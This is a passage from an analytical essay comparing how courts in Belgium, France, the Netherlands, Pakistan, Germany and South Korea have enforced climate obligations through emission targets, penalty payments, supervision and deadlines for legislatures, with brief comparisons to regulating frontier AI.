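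The judges then held that the separation of powers did not prevent them from ordering future action. According to Slautsky, they reasoned that Belgian policy had kept failing, the harm was certain if warming continued, individual rights needed effective protection, the threat was grave and urgent, and every state had to do its part. PwC Legal's *Legal deep dive into the Belgian Climate Case* (2024) adds that they relied on Article 13 of the Convention, the right to an effective remedy, and thought an injunction the most suitable remedy and possibly the only one. Belgian lawyers disagree about whether a judge may issue an injunction against harm that has not yet happened, but on the tort claim the court held that it may if the harm is certain to occur.

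The court used a two-step rule to find the number (Lavrysen, De Sadeleer and Schoukens 2026, in *Instruments of Climate Mitigation and Energy Transition*). A judge must first look for a minimum in international norms that apply directly in Belgium. If there are none, the judge may use data backed by both scientific and political consensus, which in practice means the IPCC's reports and the decisions of the UN climate conferences. The court can enforce only the minimum contribution. It said that it could not set a rate it thought desirable, or one that would be fair in view of Belgium's historical responsibility.

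No directly applicable norm set a figure for Belgium in 2030, so the second step mattered. The claimants relied on a March 2023 study by the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, who started from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature. The IPCC had put this at 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C. Rogelj then calculated Belgium's share in several ways. One gives every person an equal share and takes past emissions into account. Another, called grandfathering, gives each country a share in proportion to its current emissions.

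| Sharing rule | Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Cut by 2030 | Left of every 100 tonnes emitted in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person, counting past emissions | 67% | 81% | 19 |
| Grandfathering (the claimants' minimum) | 67% | 61% | 39 |
| Grandfathering (the court's minimum) | 50% | 55% | 45 |

The claimants asked for a 61 per cent cut, arguing that every method of sharing the budget required at least that much. The judges accepted grandfathering but rejected the two-in-three chance, because the IPCC also gives a budget of 500 billion tonnes for an even chance. Under grandfathering, a country with 0.2 per cent of world emissions would get 1 billion tonnes of that budget, compared with 0.8 billion of the smaller one. The court therefore ordered a cut of at least 55 per cent.

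Both choices lowered the figure. An even chance of exceeding 1.5°C looks like a strange standard for a duty to protect life, and grandfathering is hard to call neutral because it rewards countries for having polluted. The best defence of these choices is that the court was looking for a minimum and did not claim that 55 per cent was safe or fair. If the most lenient serious calculation requires 55 per cent, no serious calculation supports a lower target. This defence fails if a more lenient serious method exists, and a government could try to find one on appeal.

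The court's figure of 55 per cent is also the European Union's own target for 2030, although the claimants had argued that EU policy was the wrong yardstick and the court agreed that EU law did not bind it on a question of human rights. The EU target covers the Union as a whole, and EU law gives Belgium a separate target for the sectors outside the emissions trading system, a cut of at least 47 per cent. The Belgian governments can therefore argue, as the Dutch State's lawyer did in the Bonaire appeal, that a joint target does not determine what any single member state must achieve.

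### Did the order freeze policy?

An emissions target that a court set in 2023 for 2030 could freeze climate policy, because later governments would inherit it although no parliament had chosen it. The authorities framed this objection in terms of the separation of powers and the limits on what a judgment may do. Belgium's Judicial Code forbids judges to issue general, regulatory rulings. The court interpreted the ban in light of its purpose, much as the Dutch Supreme Court did in *Urgenda*, and concluded that ordering the authorities to reach a result, while leaving the means to them, was not legislating.

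The order leaves room for change in other ways too. It sets a minimum, so a government may always cut more. It applies only to 2030 and does not allocate the cuts among sectors such as transport, farming and steel. But it does freeze policy in one respect, because a government could not cut less than 55 per cent by 2030 and catch up later in the decade. The court's justification is that rights already rule this option out, and that depends on how sound the calculation of the minimum is.

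### One target for three governments

The injunction binds the federal state, Flanders and Brussels, but the 55 per cent cut applies to emissions from the whole of Belgium. Each of the three must contribute within its powers, rather than cut its own emissions by 55 per cent, and they must agree on their shares after consulting Wallonia.

The authorities objected that the environment is mainly a regional matter and that no government should answer for something outside its powers. According to PwC Legal's summary, the court replied that a final target makes sense only for the country as a whole, and that the governments it ruled against remain free to divide the work. The court also said the federal state can help even where it cannot legislate, for instance by giving the regions a place to negotiate.

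Wallonia avoided liability because it had done better than the other governments. Its emissions in 2020 were 38.5 per cent below the 1990 level, against its own target of 30 per cent, and it had put the 55 per cent target for 2030 into a draft decree. Australia's Human Rights Law Centre notes that the court also credited Wallonia with considerable action as early as 2014. Wallonia's steel industry shrank over the same period, so climate policy does not explain the whole cut. Because the court judged governments partly by their results, a government can benefit from emissions cuts that its policies did not cause.

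Wallonia's acquittal makes the order awkward to enforce. Suppose Belgium emitted 100 units in 1990 and still emits 55 in 2030, ten more than the order allows. Wallonia's emissions are part of the 55, but it has no obligation under the order. Flanders can blame Brussels for not doing more, and Brussels can blame the federal state. The court expected Wallonia's good record to make the target easier for everyone and said it would have to reassess if that changed. But PwC Legal points out that each convicted government answers only for its own share, and the governments have yet to decide what the shares are. A government might therefore benefit from never agreeing to its share.

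### The penalty that the court postponed

Klimaatzaak had asked for a penalty of one million euros for every month of non-compliance, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy*. The court said it did not yet have enough evidence that the three governments would need a penalty to comply, and it postponed its decision until official emission figures for 2022 to 2024 were available. It also wanted to see Belgium's updated national energy and climate plan, which EU law requires. If these documents showed a risk of non-compliance, it could still impose a penalty. The court also postponed a request that the authorities hand over the emissions report for 2030, under threat of a further penalty.

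Either side may bring the case back once the documents exist. In practice that will be Klimaatzaak, because a government that is behind on its target has little reason to hurry. Under this kind of supervision, the judges do almost none of the work, which falls to an association funded by donations. But the claimants do not have to prove the breach again in a new lawsuit, only show that the figures are bad.

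The second document came more than a year late. The Belgian governments agreed on a draft plan in November 2023, eight days before the judgment, and the European Commission found it insufficient. The final version was due by the end of June 2024, but negotiations within the Flemish government held it up, and the four governments did not agree on it until 6 October 2025. Lavrysen and colleagues describe the plan as far below the court-ordered target.

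Politics had meanwhile moved the other way. The Flemish environment minister, Zuhal Demir, had called the judgment judicial activism and complained that "French-speaking" judges had given it. The prime minister, Alexander De Croo, thought such cases made no practical difference. After the June 2024 elections, the green parties lost their places in the federal and Walloon governments. The new Flemish coalition agreement promises to cut emissions by 40 per cent from 2005 levels in the sectors outside emissions trading, and to move towards 47 per cent only if monitoring shows that Flanders is achieving the 40 per cent cut.

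Flanders appealed to the Court of Cassation on 18 April 2024, and the federal government did not join the appeal. The court examines only questions of law. If it quashes the judgment, other judges must decide the case again, and if it rejects the appeal, the 55 per cent order becomes final. Such an appeal does not normally suspend a Belgian civil judgment, so the order has applied since 2023. Lavrysen and colleagues, writing in May 2026, expected a ruling in the autumn. The Climate Litigation Database lists the case as pending and records no decision after November 2023, including on the penalty.

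The claimants say that nobody is carrying out the order. Klimaatzaak's *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie* ("from judgment to action") describes a campaign that the association began in the Brussels parliament on 21 September 2026, with questions for members to put to ministers. The plan the court wanted has existed since October 2025, and EU rules required the final figures for 2024 by the spring of 2026, so the conditions for reopening the penalty question seem to be met. Klimaatzaak may prefer to wait for the Court of Cassation to rule, since a penalty would lapse if that court overturned the order.

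### Grande-Synthe: deadlines without a penalty

French claimants took their cases to the administrative courts. In 2018 the mayor of Grande-Synthe, a low-lying coastal town near Dunkirk, asked the government for stronger climate measures. After receiving no answer, the mayor went to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

French law already set a target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, so the Council did not have to derive one from human rights. It asked whether the government was on course to meet that target. The official path required a cut of 12 per cent between 2024 and 2028, twice the 6 per cent planned for 2019 to 2023, and the government admitted that existing measures would not be enough. On 1 July 2021 the Council annulled the government's refusal to take further measures and ordered it to take, by 31 March 2022, all measures needed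 to meet the target.

After that date had passed, the Council found on 10 May 2023 that new measures showed a will to comply, but that there was still no sufficiently credible guarantee that France would keep to its emissions path. It set a new deadline of 30 June 2024 and required a progress report by the end of 2023. It did not add a penalty, because the government had acted, though too slowly. The case appears to have ended in October 2025, when the Council accepted that the 40 per cent target was within reach and that the government had carried out the order.

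In 2023 the Council had to judge whether measures would produce a result in 2030, and such a forecast is much more open to dispute than an inventory of past emissions. But the Council could intervene seven years before the target date, whereas a court that waits for the final figures can only establish that it is too late to meet the target.

### Affaire du siècle: a debt in tonnes

Four associations brought the *Affaire du siècle* ("case of the century") before the Paris Administrative Court after more than two million people had signed their petition. They sued over France's past emissions, which had exceeded the country's own carbon budget for 2015 to 2018 by 62 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In February 2021 the court held the state liable for the resulting ecological damage, and on 14 October 2021 it ordered the state to repair what remained of it by 31 December 2022.

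By then 15 million tonnes remained, because emissions in the pandemic year of 2020 had come in well below that year's budget. The Paris judges counted that fall in the state's favour because they were measuring how much excess carbon dioxide was still in the air, whatever had caused the reduction. The Brussels appeal judges later refused to count the pandemic fall in Belgium's emissions, because they were deciding whether governments had behaved properly, and a fall caused by a lockdown is little evidence of how good their climate policy was.

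The Paris court left the choice of measures to the government and saw no need for a penalty. In 2023 the associations went back to court to ask for a penalty of 1.1 billion euros, roughly what they thought the state had saved by its delay. The court refused on 22 December 2023. It found that the state was a few million tonnes short at the deadline, but that a further fall in emissions in early 2023 had covered the shortfall. The repair was late but complete, so there was nothing left for a penalty to enforce. The associations objected that a mild winter and high energy prices had caused much of the fall in emissions.

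This outcome follows if a penalty's purpose is to bring about compliance, because the penalty then becomes pointless once the state complies, however late and for whatever reason. A government that expects emissions to fall anyway can therefore wait. A court can prevent this only by fixing the penalty in advance, so that the sum falls due on the day the state misses the deadline.

### A penalty fixed in advance: the Dutch nitrogen case

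On 22 January 2025, The Hague District Court ruled against the Dutch State in a case that Greenpeace had brought about nitrogen pollution from farms, traffic and industry. The court found that the State was acting unlawfully because it had not stopped the decline of nitrogen-sensitive nature, and it attached a penalty of ten million euros to its order (Hanrath, Nilwik and Stolk, 2025). The State must bring half of the sensitive area below the harmful level of nitrogen by the end of 2030, starting with the most vulnerable habitats, or pay the penalty to Greenpeace.

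As in *Grande-Synthe*, the target came from the state's own statute, so the judges were enforcing a choice that parliament had made. The penalty is also simple, because nobody will have to persuade a court in 2031 that one is needed. But it is small. Ten million euros is about 0.04 per cent of the roughly 24 billion that an earlier Dutch cabinet had planned to spend on the countryside and nitrogen, so a minister who compared only the costs would pay the penalty. A single sum also gives the State no reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline, whereas a monthly penalty keeps growing.

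### Supervision without money

In Pakistan, the Lahore High Court prompted a good deal of government action without imposing any penalty. Asghar Leghari, a farmer, complained in 2015 that the government was not carrying out its 2012 climate policy or its plan for implementing it. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah ordered the relevant ministries to name an official responsible for climate change and to list actions they could finish by the end of that year. Ten days later he created a commission, led by the environmental lawyer Parvez Hassan, to monitor the work and report back to him, and he kept the case open. In January 2018, after the commission reported that the authorities had carried out about two thirds of the priority actions, the court replaced it with a smaller standing committee to serve as a link between the court and the government.

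The two-thirds figure came from a body that included officials of the ministries it was monitoring, and many of the priority actions were preparatory steps. It is little evidence of progress on emissions or flood protection. But the method solved a problem that a penalty would not have solved. The Pakistani government had a policy and did not particularly object to it, but the work had stalled because no official was responsible for it. In Belgium the obstacle is that the governments disagree about who should pay, and a commission could do less about that.

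Brussels judges have also tried a measure that works without further enforcement by the claimants. On 29 October 2025 the Court of First Instance held that the Brussels-Capital Region had failed in its duty of care, because its planning rules allowed builders to keep covering land that absorbs carbon and rainwater. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court suspended building on open sites larger than half a hectare until the Region adopts its new land-use plan, and at the latest until 31 December 2026. The Region appealed. Such an order protects the land while the government prepares its plan, and gives a government that wants construction to resume a reason to finish it. The fixed end date weakens that incentive, because the ban lapses even if the Region does nothing.

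### Does it help to fine a state?

A money penalty may not deter a state that pays it to itself, because the state, unlike a company, has no less money afterwards. The French air pollution litigation is the best test of this, since the Council of State imposed a penalty there, which it declined to do in *Grande-Synthe*. In 2017 the Council ordered the government to bring nitrogen dioxide and fine particles below the legal limits. Several cities still exceeded them three years later, so the Council threatened a penalty of ten million euros for every half-year of delay, at the time a record for a French administrative court. In August 2021 it ordered the state to pay the first ten million.

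French law lets a court withhold part of a penalty from the claimant and pay it into the state budget, but the judges saw that this would be absurd when the state was the debtor. So the Council gave 100,000 euros to the association Les Amis de la Terre, which had brought the case, and almost all the rest to public bodies that work on pollution and health. The largest share, 3.3 million euros, went to the national agency for the ecological transition. Because the state also funds these agencies, a government could in principle cut an agency's next grant by the same amount, and the penalty would then have cost the state nothing.

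By the end of 2023 the state had had to pay a total of 40 million euros. Over the same period the number of areas above the limits fell until only Paris and Lyon remained, and in 2025 the Council closed the case. The penalty may have helped, but cars were also getting cleaner and the pandemic had reduced traffic, and nobody can confidently separate these effects. The penalty's more plausible contribution was political. In August 2021, October 2022 and November 2023 the Council reviewed the figures and announced that the state had still not fully complied, and the money involved made the announcements news.

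A penalty for failing to cut emissions can do harm if the State pays it with money set aside for cutting them. In November 2025 the Dutch member of parliament Teunissen (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Teunissen*, asked the climate minister about reports that the State might use the Climate Fund to pay court penalties and the cost of emergency measures. In its reply to similar questions, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government distinguished the Climate Act from duties under EU law and the European Convention. The Act obliges the cabinet only to make an effort, for which parliament can hold it to account. A court can rule on the EU and Convention duties.

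Klimaatzaak's claim would avoid the problem of circular payments, because the money would go to the association. But one million euros a month is about one euro a year for each inhabitant of Belgium, and the three governments would presumably share the bill. That is trivial compared with the cost of the policies needed to cut emissions by 55 per cent. The penalty could still matter if each payment reminded voters that their government was breaking the law, although a government whose voters dislike climate policy might not mind much.

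Larger penalties do not guarantee compliance either. Dutch courts have long ordered the immigration service to decide overdue asylum applications, with penalties payable to the applicants if it does not. *Rechter sloopt wet tegen IND-dwangsommen in asielzaken na 179 miljoen*, a polemical article in the right-wing outlet De Dagelijkse Standaard, based partly on reporting by the broadcaster NOS, puts the payments at 79 million euros in 2025 and 100 million in the first half of 2026. This money leaves the state, yet the bill still grew. The likeliest reason is that the service could not decide the cases fast enough, and penalties do not give it more trained case officers.

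Parliament responded by abolishing these penalties. The Senate agreed in October 2026. On 3 December, the Hague District Court, sitting in Amsterdam, refused to apply the abolition in four cases. It held that applicants need some means of pressing the state for a decision, that EU law guarantees them effective legal protection, and that the ministry had offered nothing to replace the penalties.

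## A deadline for the legislature: Neubauer and the South Korean ruling

The Dutch, Belgian and French judges addressed their orders to governments, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that courts may not order a law with specific content. By contrast, constitutional courts in Germany and South Korea have told their parliaments to legislate on climate change by a fixed date. The German parliament passed its law eighteen months early and did more than the court had required. The South Korean parliament took two years, missed its deadline by six months, and passed a law that climate groups consider unconstitutional.

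### Why a constitutional court may do this

Dutch courts may not order the state to legislate, partly because a civil judgment binds only the parties. That reason doesn't apply to a constitutional court. In Germany, people who believe that a statute violates their fundamental rights can file a constitutional complaint against it, and the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on the statute has the force of law for everyone. Parliament and the government can defend the statute, as both did in the climate case.

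The concern that judges should stay out of lawmaking is also much weaker, because the constitution gives the Court the task of reviewing whether statutes are constitutional. A court that may annul a law interferes less by leaving it in force and giving parliament time to fix it. The court explains what the constitution requires, and parliament decides how to meet those requirements.

This power is easiest to use when there is already a statute to test. One of the four complaints that the Court decided together in *Neubauer* was filed in 2018, when Germany had no climate act, and challenged the state's failure to pass suitable laws. Parliament passed the Federal Climate Change Act in December 2019. The Court held that complainants could therefore no longer challenge a complete failure to legislate and had to show what was wrong with the Act.

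### Null or merely incompatible

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court normally declares an unconstitutional provision null, which means it has no legal effect and in principle never had any. But the Court explained in another judgment that it may instead declare a provision only incompatible with the constitution and order that it continue to apply for a limited time. The Court often does this when a statute treats two groups unequally, since parliament could fix the inequality by giving a benefit to both groups or to neither.

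In the climate case the Court had a different reason, given in the full German text of the decision, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 24. März 2021* (2021). The Court does not declare a law null if the result would be even further from what the constitution demands. The Act capped Germany's emissions until 2030, and without it no overall national limit would have applied in those years. The country might then have used up still more of the carbon dioxide it could emit before becoming climate-neutral.

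Suppose that 100 units of the emissions budget remained in 2020 and that the Act let the country use 80 of them by 2030. The complainants object that 20 units are too few for the decades after 2030. If the Court strikes down the Act and the country then uses 90 units by 2030, only 10 remain, and the complainants are worse off than they were under the Act. A declaration of incompatibility keeps the inadequate cap in force while parliament works on a better law.

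In practice the loss would have been smaller than in this example, because European law would still have limited German emissions. It capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry across the Union and required Germany to cut its other emissions by 38 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. But the Court was concerned with an overall national limit, which only the German Act set.

### What the Court ordered in Neubauer

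The Act required emissions to fall to at least 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emission limits for sectors such as transport and buildings until then. For the years after 2030, it did little more than require the government, in 2025, to set further, decreasing limits by ordinance (a rule the government makes under powers from parliament).

In a decision of 24 March 2021, published on 29 April, the Court declared by eight votes to none that the 55 per cent target and the yearly amounts were incompatible with fundamental rights "insofar as" the Act lacked sufficient rules for the period from 2031. It ordered the legislature to supply those rules by 31 December 2022 and left the existing provisions in force.

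The Court objected to the rules for the years before 2030 because a gap in the rules for the years after put people's future freedom at risk. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, and the carbon dioxide that one generation emits uses up a limited budget. The constitution obliges the state to reach climate neutrality, so generous limits now will force it to impose severe restrictions later. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's official English summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act irreversibly pushed major burdens onto the period after 2030. Although nobody could know in 2021 whether these burdens would be unbearable, the Court held that the risk was serious enough for parliament to take precautions, and that the right precaution was a path for cutting emissions that people could plan by. Carmakers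 and landlords who can see when the permitted emissions will run out have time to replace old technology.

The instruction for 2025 fell short of that purpose. It required the government to act only once, and its wording would have let the government set amounts for just two years, up to 2032. It also came late, because a decision in 2025 about emissions from 2031 leaves about five years to prepare, which the Court thought too short for many kinds of production and consumption.

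The Act's other defect was that it left too much to the government. The amount of emissions still allowed determines how heavily the state will restrict people's freedom, so the Court held that parliament must set that amount itself or at least give the government essential criteria for doing so. The Act let the Bundestag take part in making the ordinances, but the Court did not accept this as a substitute for a statute because it lacks the public debate of a full legislative procedure. The Court had recognized decades earlier, in a nuclear power case, that rigid statutes can weaken protection in fields where knowledge changes fast. It answered that climate law has to set developments in motion, not merely keep pace with them. This reasoning would be harder to apply to frontier AI, where keeping pace is a large part of the difficulty.

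Parliament could comply by fixing the later amounts itself, or by setting percentage targets for particular years, adding details of the path towards them, and leaving the rest to the government. If it kept the ordinance, it had to oblige the government to decide before 2025, or state well in advance how far into the future the decision must reach. It did not have to specify every year up to 2050, because the judges accepted that nobody could predict technology that far ahead and that fixing a path too early might waste opportunities.

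### What the Court rejected

The complainants lost on most of what they asked for. They had argued that the 55 per cent target violated the state's duty to protect their lives and health. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) agreed that this duty covers climate change, but it finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. A state that ignored climate neutrality or relied on adaptation alone would fail this test. Germany passed because it had a neutrality goal and emission limits until 2030.

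The successful claim in *Neubauer* was about future restrictions on freedom, so some German cases outside climate law are closer precedents for finding that a state failed to protect people. The Court found breaches of the duty to protect life in its abortion judgments of 1975 and 1993, and set transitional rules that applied until parliament passed new ones. In December 2021 it found that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination if hospitals had to ration intensive care, and it ordered parliament to act without delay.

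The Court set no number either, although the government's advisory council on the environment had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The permitted emissions would have largely used this up by 2030. Two of the complaints relied on a figure of 3.465 billion tonnes, based on Germany's share of world population. The judges held that the council's budget was too uncertain to serve as an exact standard, so exceeding it was not, for the time being, unconstitutional. They also held that Parliament had to take such estimates into account and had a special duty of care where the evidence points to serious or irreversible harm.

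Two and a half years after Neubauer, the Brussels Court of Appeal used a similar carbon budget to order emissions cuts of 55 per cent. The science was much the same in both cases. The Belgian judges looked for the lowest figure that any serious method would support, while the German judges asked whether parliament had clearly overstepped its discretion. A wide range of estimates makes the German test easier for a government to pass, since it needs only one defensible method.

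The remedy's dependence on the budget also limited its reach. In January 2022 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022) unanimously refused to hear complaints, mostly from minors, against several German states. The complainants wanted state laws with their own reduction paths. But no rule gave each state a fixed share of the national effort, so a state had no budget of its own that it could use up too early at the expense of later years.

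### Eight weeks in 2021

The cabinet approved an amendment thirteen days after the Court published its decision, and the Bundestag passed it on 24 June 2021. It came into force at the end of August.

| | Act of 2019 | What the Court required | Amendment of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 2030, against 1990 | 55% | No change | 65% |
| Years after 2030 | Government to set amounts once, in 2025 | Sufficient rules, by the end of 2022 | Yearly targets from 67% in 2031 to 88% in 2040 |
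| Climate neutrality | 2050 | No change | 2045 |

Only the change in the middle row responds to the order. The other two changed parts of the Act that the Court had left standing, although the higher 2030 target fits the Court's reasoning. If the problem is that too little of the budget will remain after 2030, the most direct solution is to emit less before then, and some German lawyers thought the decision implied this.

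Several authors credit the Court with the new Act. *Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht*, an academic paper, describes the ruling as a thunderclap that led at once to a new version of the Act. A study published by SFV, a solar energy association, calls the new Act a direct consequence of the ruling. SFV was one of the complainants and had a stake in that reading, but the dates support it. Before the ruling, the government had shown no sign of setting yearly targets for the 2030s.

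Politics explains parliament's speed better than the deadline does, since the deadline was still a year and a half away. A federal election was due in September 2021, the Greens were leading or close to leading the polls that spring, and the governing parties competed to show that they had understood the judgment. The European Union had also raised its 2030 emissions reduction target from 40 to 55 per cent in December 2020, so Germany would have had to tighten its plans anyway. If the Court had issued the same decision a year after an election, parliament might well have used most of the time allowed.

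It is reasonable to credit the remedy with the yearly targets after 2030, which corrected a defined legal fault, and the politics of 2021 with the early date and much of the rise to 65 per cent. This is a judgment based on a single case. Later events fit this view, since the targets survived but political support for enforcing them did not.

### Loosening the Act in 2024

Under the 2019 Act, if a sector emitted too much in a year, the responsible ministry had to present an emergency programme within three months. The transport and buildings sectors triggered this requirement repeatedly. An amendment that came into force in July 2024 abolished the yearly check on each sector. The government now has to act only if official projections show, two years in a row, that Germany will exceed its total emissions limit for 2021 to 2030. Sectors that emit less than planned can offset those that emit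 more.

The amendment kept the targets of 65 and 88 per cent and the 2045 date, so it did not undo what the Court had ordered. It did weaken the part of the Act that forced ministers to respond when emissions were too high. Economists can defend the change, since it makes sense to cut emissions where doing so costs least if only the total matters. The objection is that replacing a country's boilers or cars takes many years, and a transport minister who can rely on the power sector's emissions cuts may leave that work to a successor.

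Before the Act passed, nine legal scholars argued in Verfassungsblog's *Verfassungsblatt August* (2023) for effective measures instead of a diluted Act. Thomas Groß, a law professor, harshly assessed the first two years after the ruling in a Verfassungsblog article (2023) whose title refers to a widespread refusal to take it in.

New complaints followed both amendments. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe brought a constitutional complaint (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*) on behalf of individual complainants. It challenges the Act as amended in 2021 and again relies on freedom over time. In September 2024 more than 54,000 people joined a complaint that Greenpeace and Germanwatch had organised against the loosened Act, and other groups filed their own. The dispute over whether the government's climate programme contains enough measures went to the administrative courts.

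These complaints show that a declaration of incompatibility does little to constrain parliament once it has complied. The Court does not keep the case open, and it had attached no conditions to later amendments. A complainant who thinks parliament has since weakened the law must file a new complaint against the amended text.

### The South Korean ruling

A youth climate group filed the first South Korean complaint in March 2020. Three more followed, including one on behalf of children, one of them unborn. The four complaints had 255 complainants in total, and the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) decided them together on 29 August 2024.

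The Framework Act on Carbon Neutrality and Green Growth required a cut of at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, and a presidential decree had set the figure at 40. The Act also aimed at neutrality by 2050 but set no target for the two decades between. The Court held unanimously that Article 8(1), which contained the 35 per cent target, did not conform to the constitution. It left the article in force until parliament amended it and set a deadline of 28 February 2026. This type of ruling is the Korean counterpart of a declaration of incompatibility. The gap in the Act was almost the same as the one in Germany's law.

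According to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court*, the Korean judges found a violation of the state's duty to protect fundamental rights, the claim that had failed in Germany. The Korean ruling is therefore the better example of this remedy being used against inadequate protection. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* adds that the new targets had to be based on scientific facts, international standards and the country's fair share of the global effort. These criteria guide parliament more closely than the German ones, though a "fair share" could still justify a wide range of targets.

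As in Germany, the complainants failed to overturn the 2030 target. The government had calculated its 40 per cent cut by comparing total emissions in 2018 (727.6 million tonnes) with its goal for net emissions in 2030 (436.6 million tonnes). Net emissions exclude what forests and carbon storage absorb. Measured against net emissions in 2018 (686.3 million tonnes), the cut is only 36.4 per cent. Asia Business Daily reports that five of the nine judges objected to this method, but a constitutional complaint needs six votes to succeed.

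### Two years to pass an amendment

Parliament's climate committee did not set up a public deliberation body until the beginning of February 2026, less than a month before the deadline, according to *‘탄소중립기본법’, 국회 본회의로···환경단체 “위헌” “무책임” 반발* in the Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문). The body held discussions with 300 citizens and 40 representatives of younger generations. Parliament missed the deadline, which the climate minister, Kim Sung-whan, blamed in June on a lack of agreement between the parties and between ministries, as 김 (2026) records in *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야*. The martial law crisis of December 2024, the removal of the president and an early election had also taken up much of the first year after the ruling.

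In July 2026 the parties ended their dispute over numbers by agreeing on ranges. The committee approved the bill on 13 August by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and parliament passed it on 26 August, six months late. The ranges, also listed in Enerdata's *South Korea legally binds its climate targets for 2035-2045 period* (2026), are cuts from 2018 levels. The middle column shows the cut the country would reach if it reduced emissions by the same amount every year from 2018 to zero in 2050.

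| Year | Lower limit | Equal yearly cuts from 2018 to 2050 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53% | 53.1% | 61% |
| 2040 | 69% | 68.8% | 80% |
| 2045 | 84% | 84.4% | 90% |

The lower limit follows a straight line, and the upper limit follows a path with larger cuts at the start. If emissions fall evenly between the dates in the table and reach zero in 2050, the lower path allows about 40 per cent more emissions from 2035 to 2050 than the upper one.

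The government will set the exact figure for 2040 by June 2031 and the figure for 2045 by June 2036, both by presidential decree. Until then the lower limit matters most, because the amendment bases emissions trading and other regulation on it. Bizhankook's *Controversy Over ‘Effectiveness’ of Carbon Neutrality Act Amendment Containing ‘Lower Limit’* (2026) quotes an activist from the climate group Plan 1.5 who calls the upper limit a floating number unconnected to any regulation.

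Plan 1.5 and other groups argue that the straight line shifts an excessive burden to the future, which is the fault the Court had found. They also point out that 77.9 per cent of the citizens' panel wanted larger cuts early on. Supporters of the deal can answer that equal yearly cuts, in tonnes, are a natural reading of a fair distribution over time and that the Court prescribed no path. But carbon dioxide accumulates, so the fairness of a path depends on the total emissions it allows, and the lower limit seems to have been set by drawing a straight line rather than by working from a carbon budget.

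A further clause could matter more than either limit. *온실가스 2045년까지 2018년 대비 84~90% 감축 추진*, a report in the daily Segye Ilbo (세계일보), notes that the government may change the targets in view of the available means of reduction and the conditions for carrying them out. The clause does little harm if it only permits changes within the range, but if it lets a government go below the lower limit, parliament has handed back much of the decision that the Court told it to make. The wording of the decrees, or another complaint, will have to settle which reading applies.

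The amendment meets the formal demand. A statute now covers the years after 2030, and businesses know the minimum for 2045 almost two decades ahead. It is less detailed than the German amendment, setting targets for three years where the German Act sets them for ten. The South Korean deadline was about two months shorter, counting from publication, but the remedies were otherwise nearly identical. The German parliament needed eight weeks and the South Korean parliament two years, which supports the view that the timing in both countries came mainly from politics.

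### When parliament misses the deadline

No court can make members of parliament vote for a bill, and none of the constitutional courts discussed here imposes penalty payments on a legislature. The consequences of a missed deadline depend on how the judges worded the order.

In South Korea, a provision kept in force until a deadline normally lapses when the deadline passes. In 2019 the Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of 2020 to replace the criminal ban on abortion. Parliament did not act, and the ban ceased to apply on 1 January 2021. 경향신문's *기후특위, 2040년 69~80%·2045년 84~90% 온실가스 감축 목표 합의* explains that in the climate case the Court kept Article 8(1) in force to avoid the disruption that losing it would cause. The climate ruling is worded the same way as the abortion ruling, so Article 8(1) presumably lost its effect at the end of February 2026. If so, the country had no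 statutory target for 2030 until the amendment, and the decree that set 40 per cent lost the provision it depended on. The aim of neutrality by 2050 was in another article and remained in force.

Whether a lapse puts pressure on parliament depends on who needs the law. The same court had given parliament until the end of 2015 to redraw the electoral districts. Parliament missed the deadline, which left South Korea without valid districts a few months before a general election. Members could not be re-elected without them, and they passed a new map in March 2016. A climate target restrains the state, so a government that finds it inconvenient loses nothing when it lapses. The lapse of a protective law like this would instead harm the people who won the case.

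The German order avoided this result. It kept the existing provisions applicable without an end date, so the 55 per cent target would have stood even if parliament had done nothing by the end of 2022. But parliament would have faced no legal consequence for missing the deadline. In such cases the Court can announce that it will take the matter up again, as it did in July 2016, after parliament missed a deadline to reform inheritance tax. Parliament agreed on a new law that autumn.

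German judges have also decided in advance what happens if parliament misses a deadline. The Court had objected in 1977 and 1990 that civil servants with three or more children were paid too little, and parliament had not corrected this. In 1998 the Court gave parliament until the end of 1999 to do so. It ruled that if parliament failed, these civil servants could claim a supplement for the third and each further child equal to 115 per cent of the average need under social assistance. Ordinary courts could then award the money without waiting for a law.

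A climate ruling could contain a fallback of this kind, such as a rule that permitted emissions fall in equal steps to zero by 2050 unless parliament decides otherwise. This would give parliament a reason to act and protect the complainants if it didn't. But judges would have to choose the emissions path themselves, and in *Neubauer* the court declined to set any numbers.

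## Annulling a plan that is too vague: the Irish and British rulings

Judges routinely quash, or annul, unlawful permits and regulations, and the government then has to decide again. Ireland's Supreme Court has done the same to a national climate plan.

A court can quash a plan only if the government has published one. There must also be a statute that prescribes what the plan must contain, because a plan can be vague or foolish without being unlawful. Climate policy often meets both conditions because many countries have climate acts that require ministers to publish plans. Laws on frontier AI rarely require this.

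### Ireland's first climate plan

Ireland's Climate Action and Low Carbon Development Act 2015 required the environment minister to draw up a national mitigation plan within eighteen months, and a new one at least every five years. The plan had to "specify the manner" in which Ireland would become a low-carbon, climate-resilient and environmentally sustainable economy by 2050, and list the measures that each minister would take.

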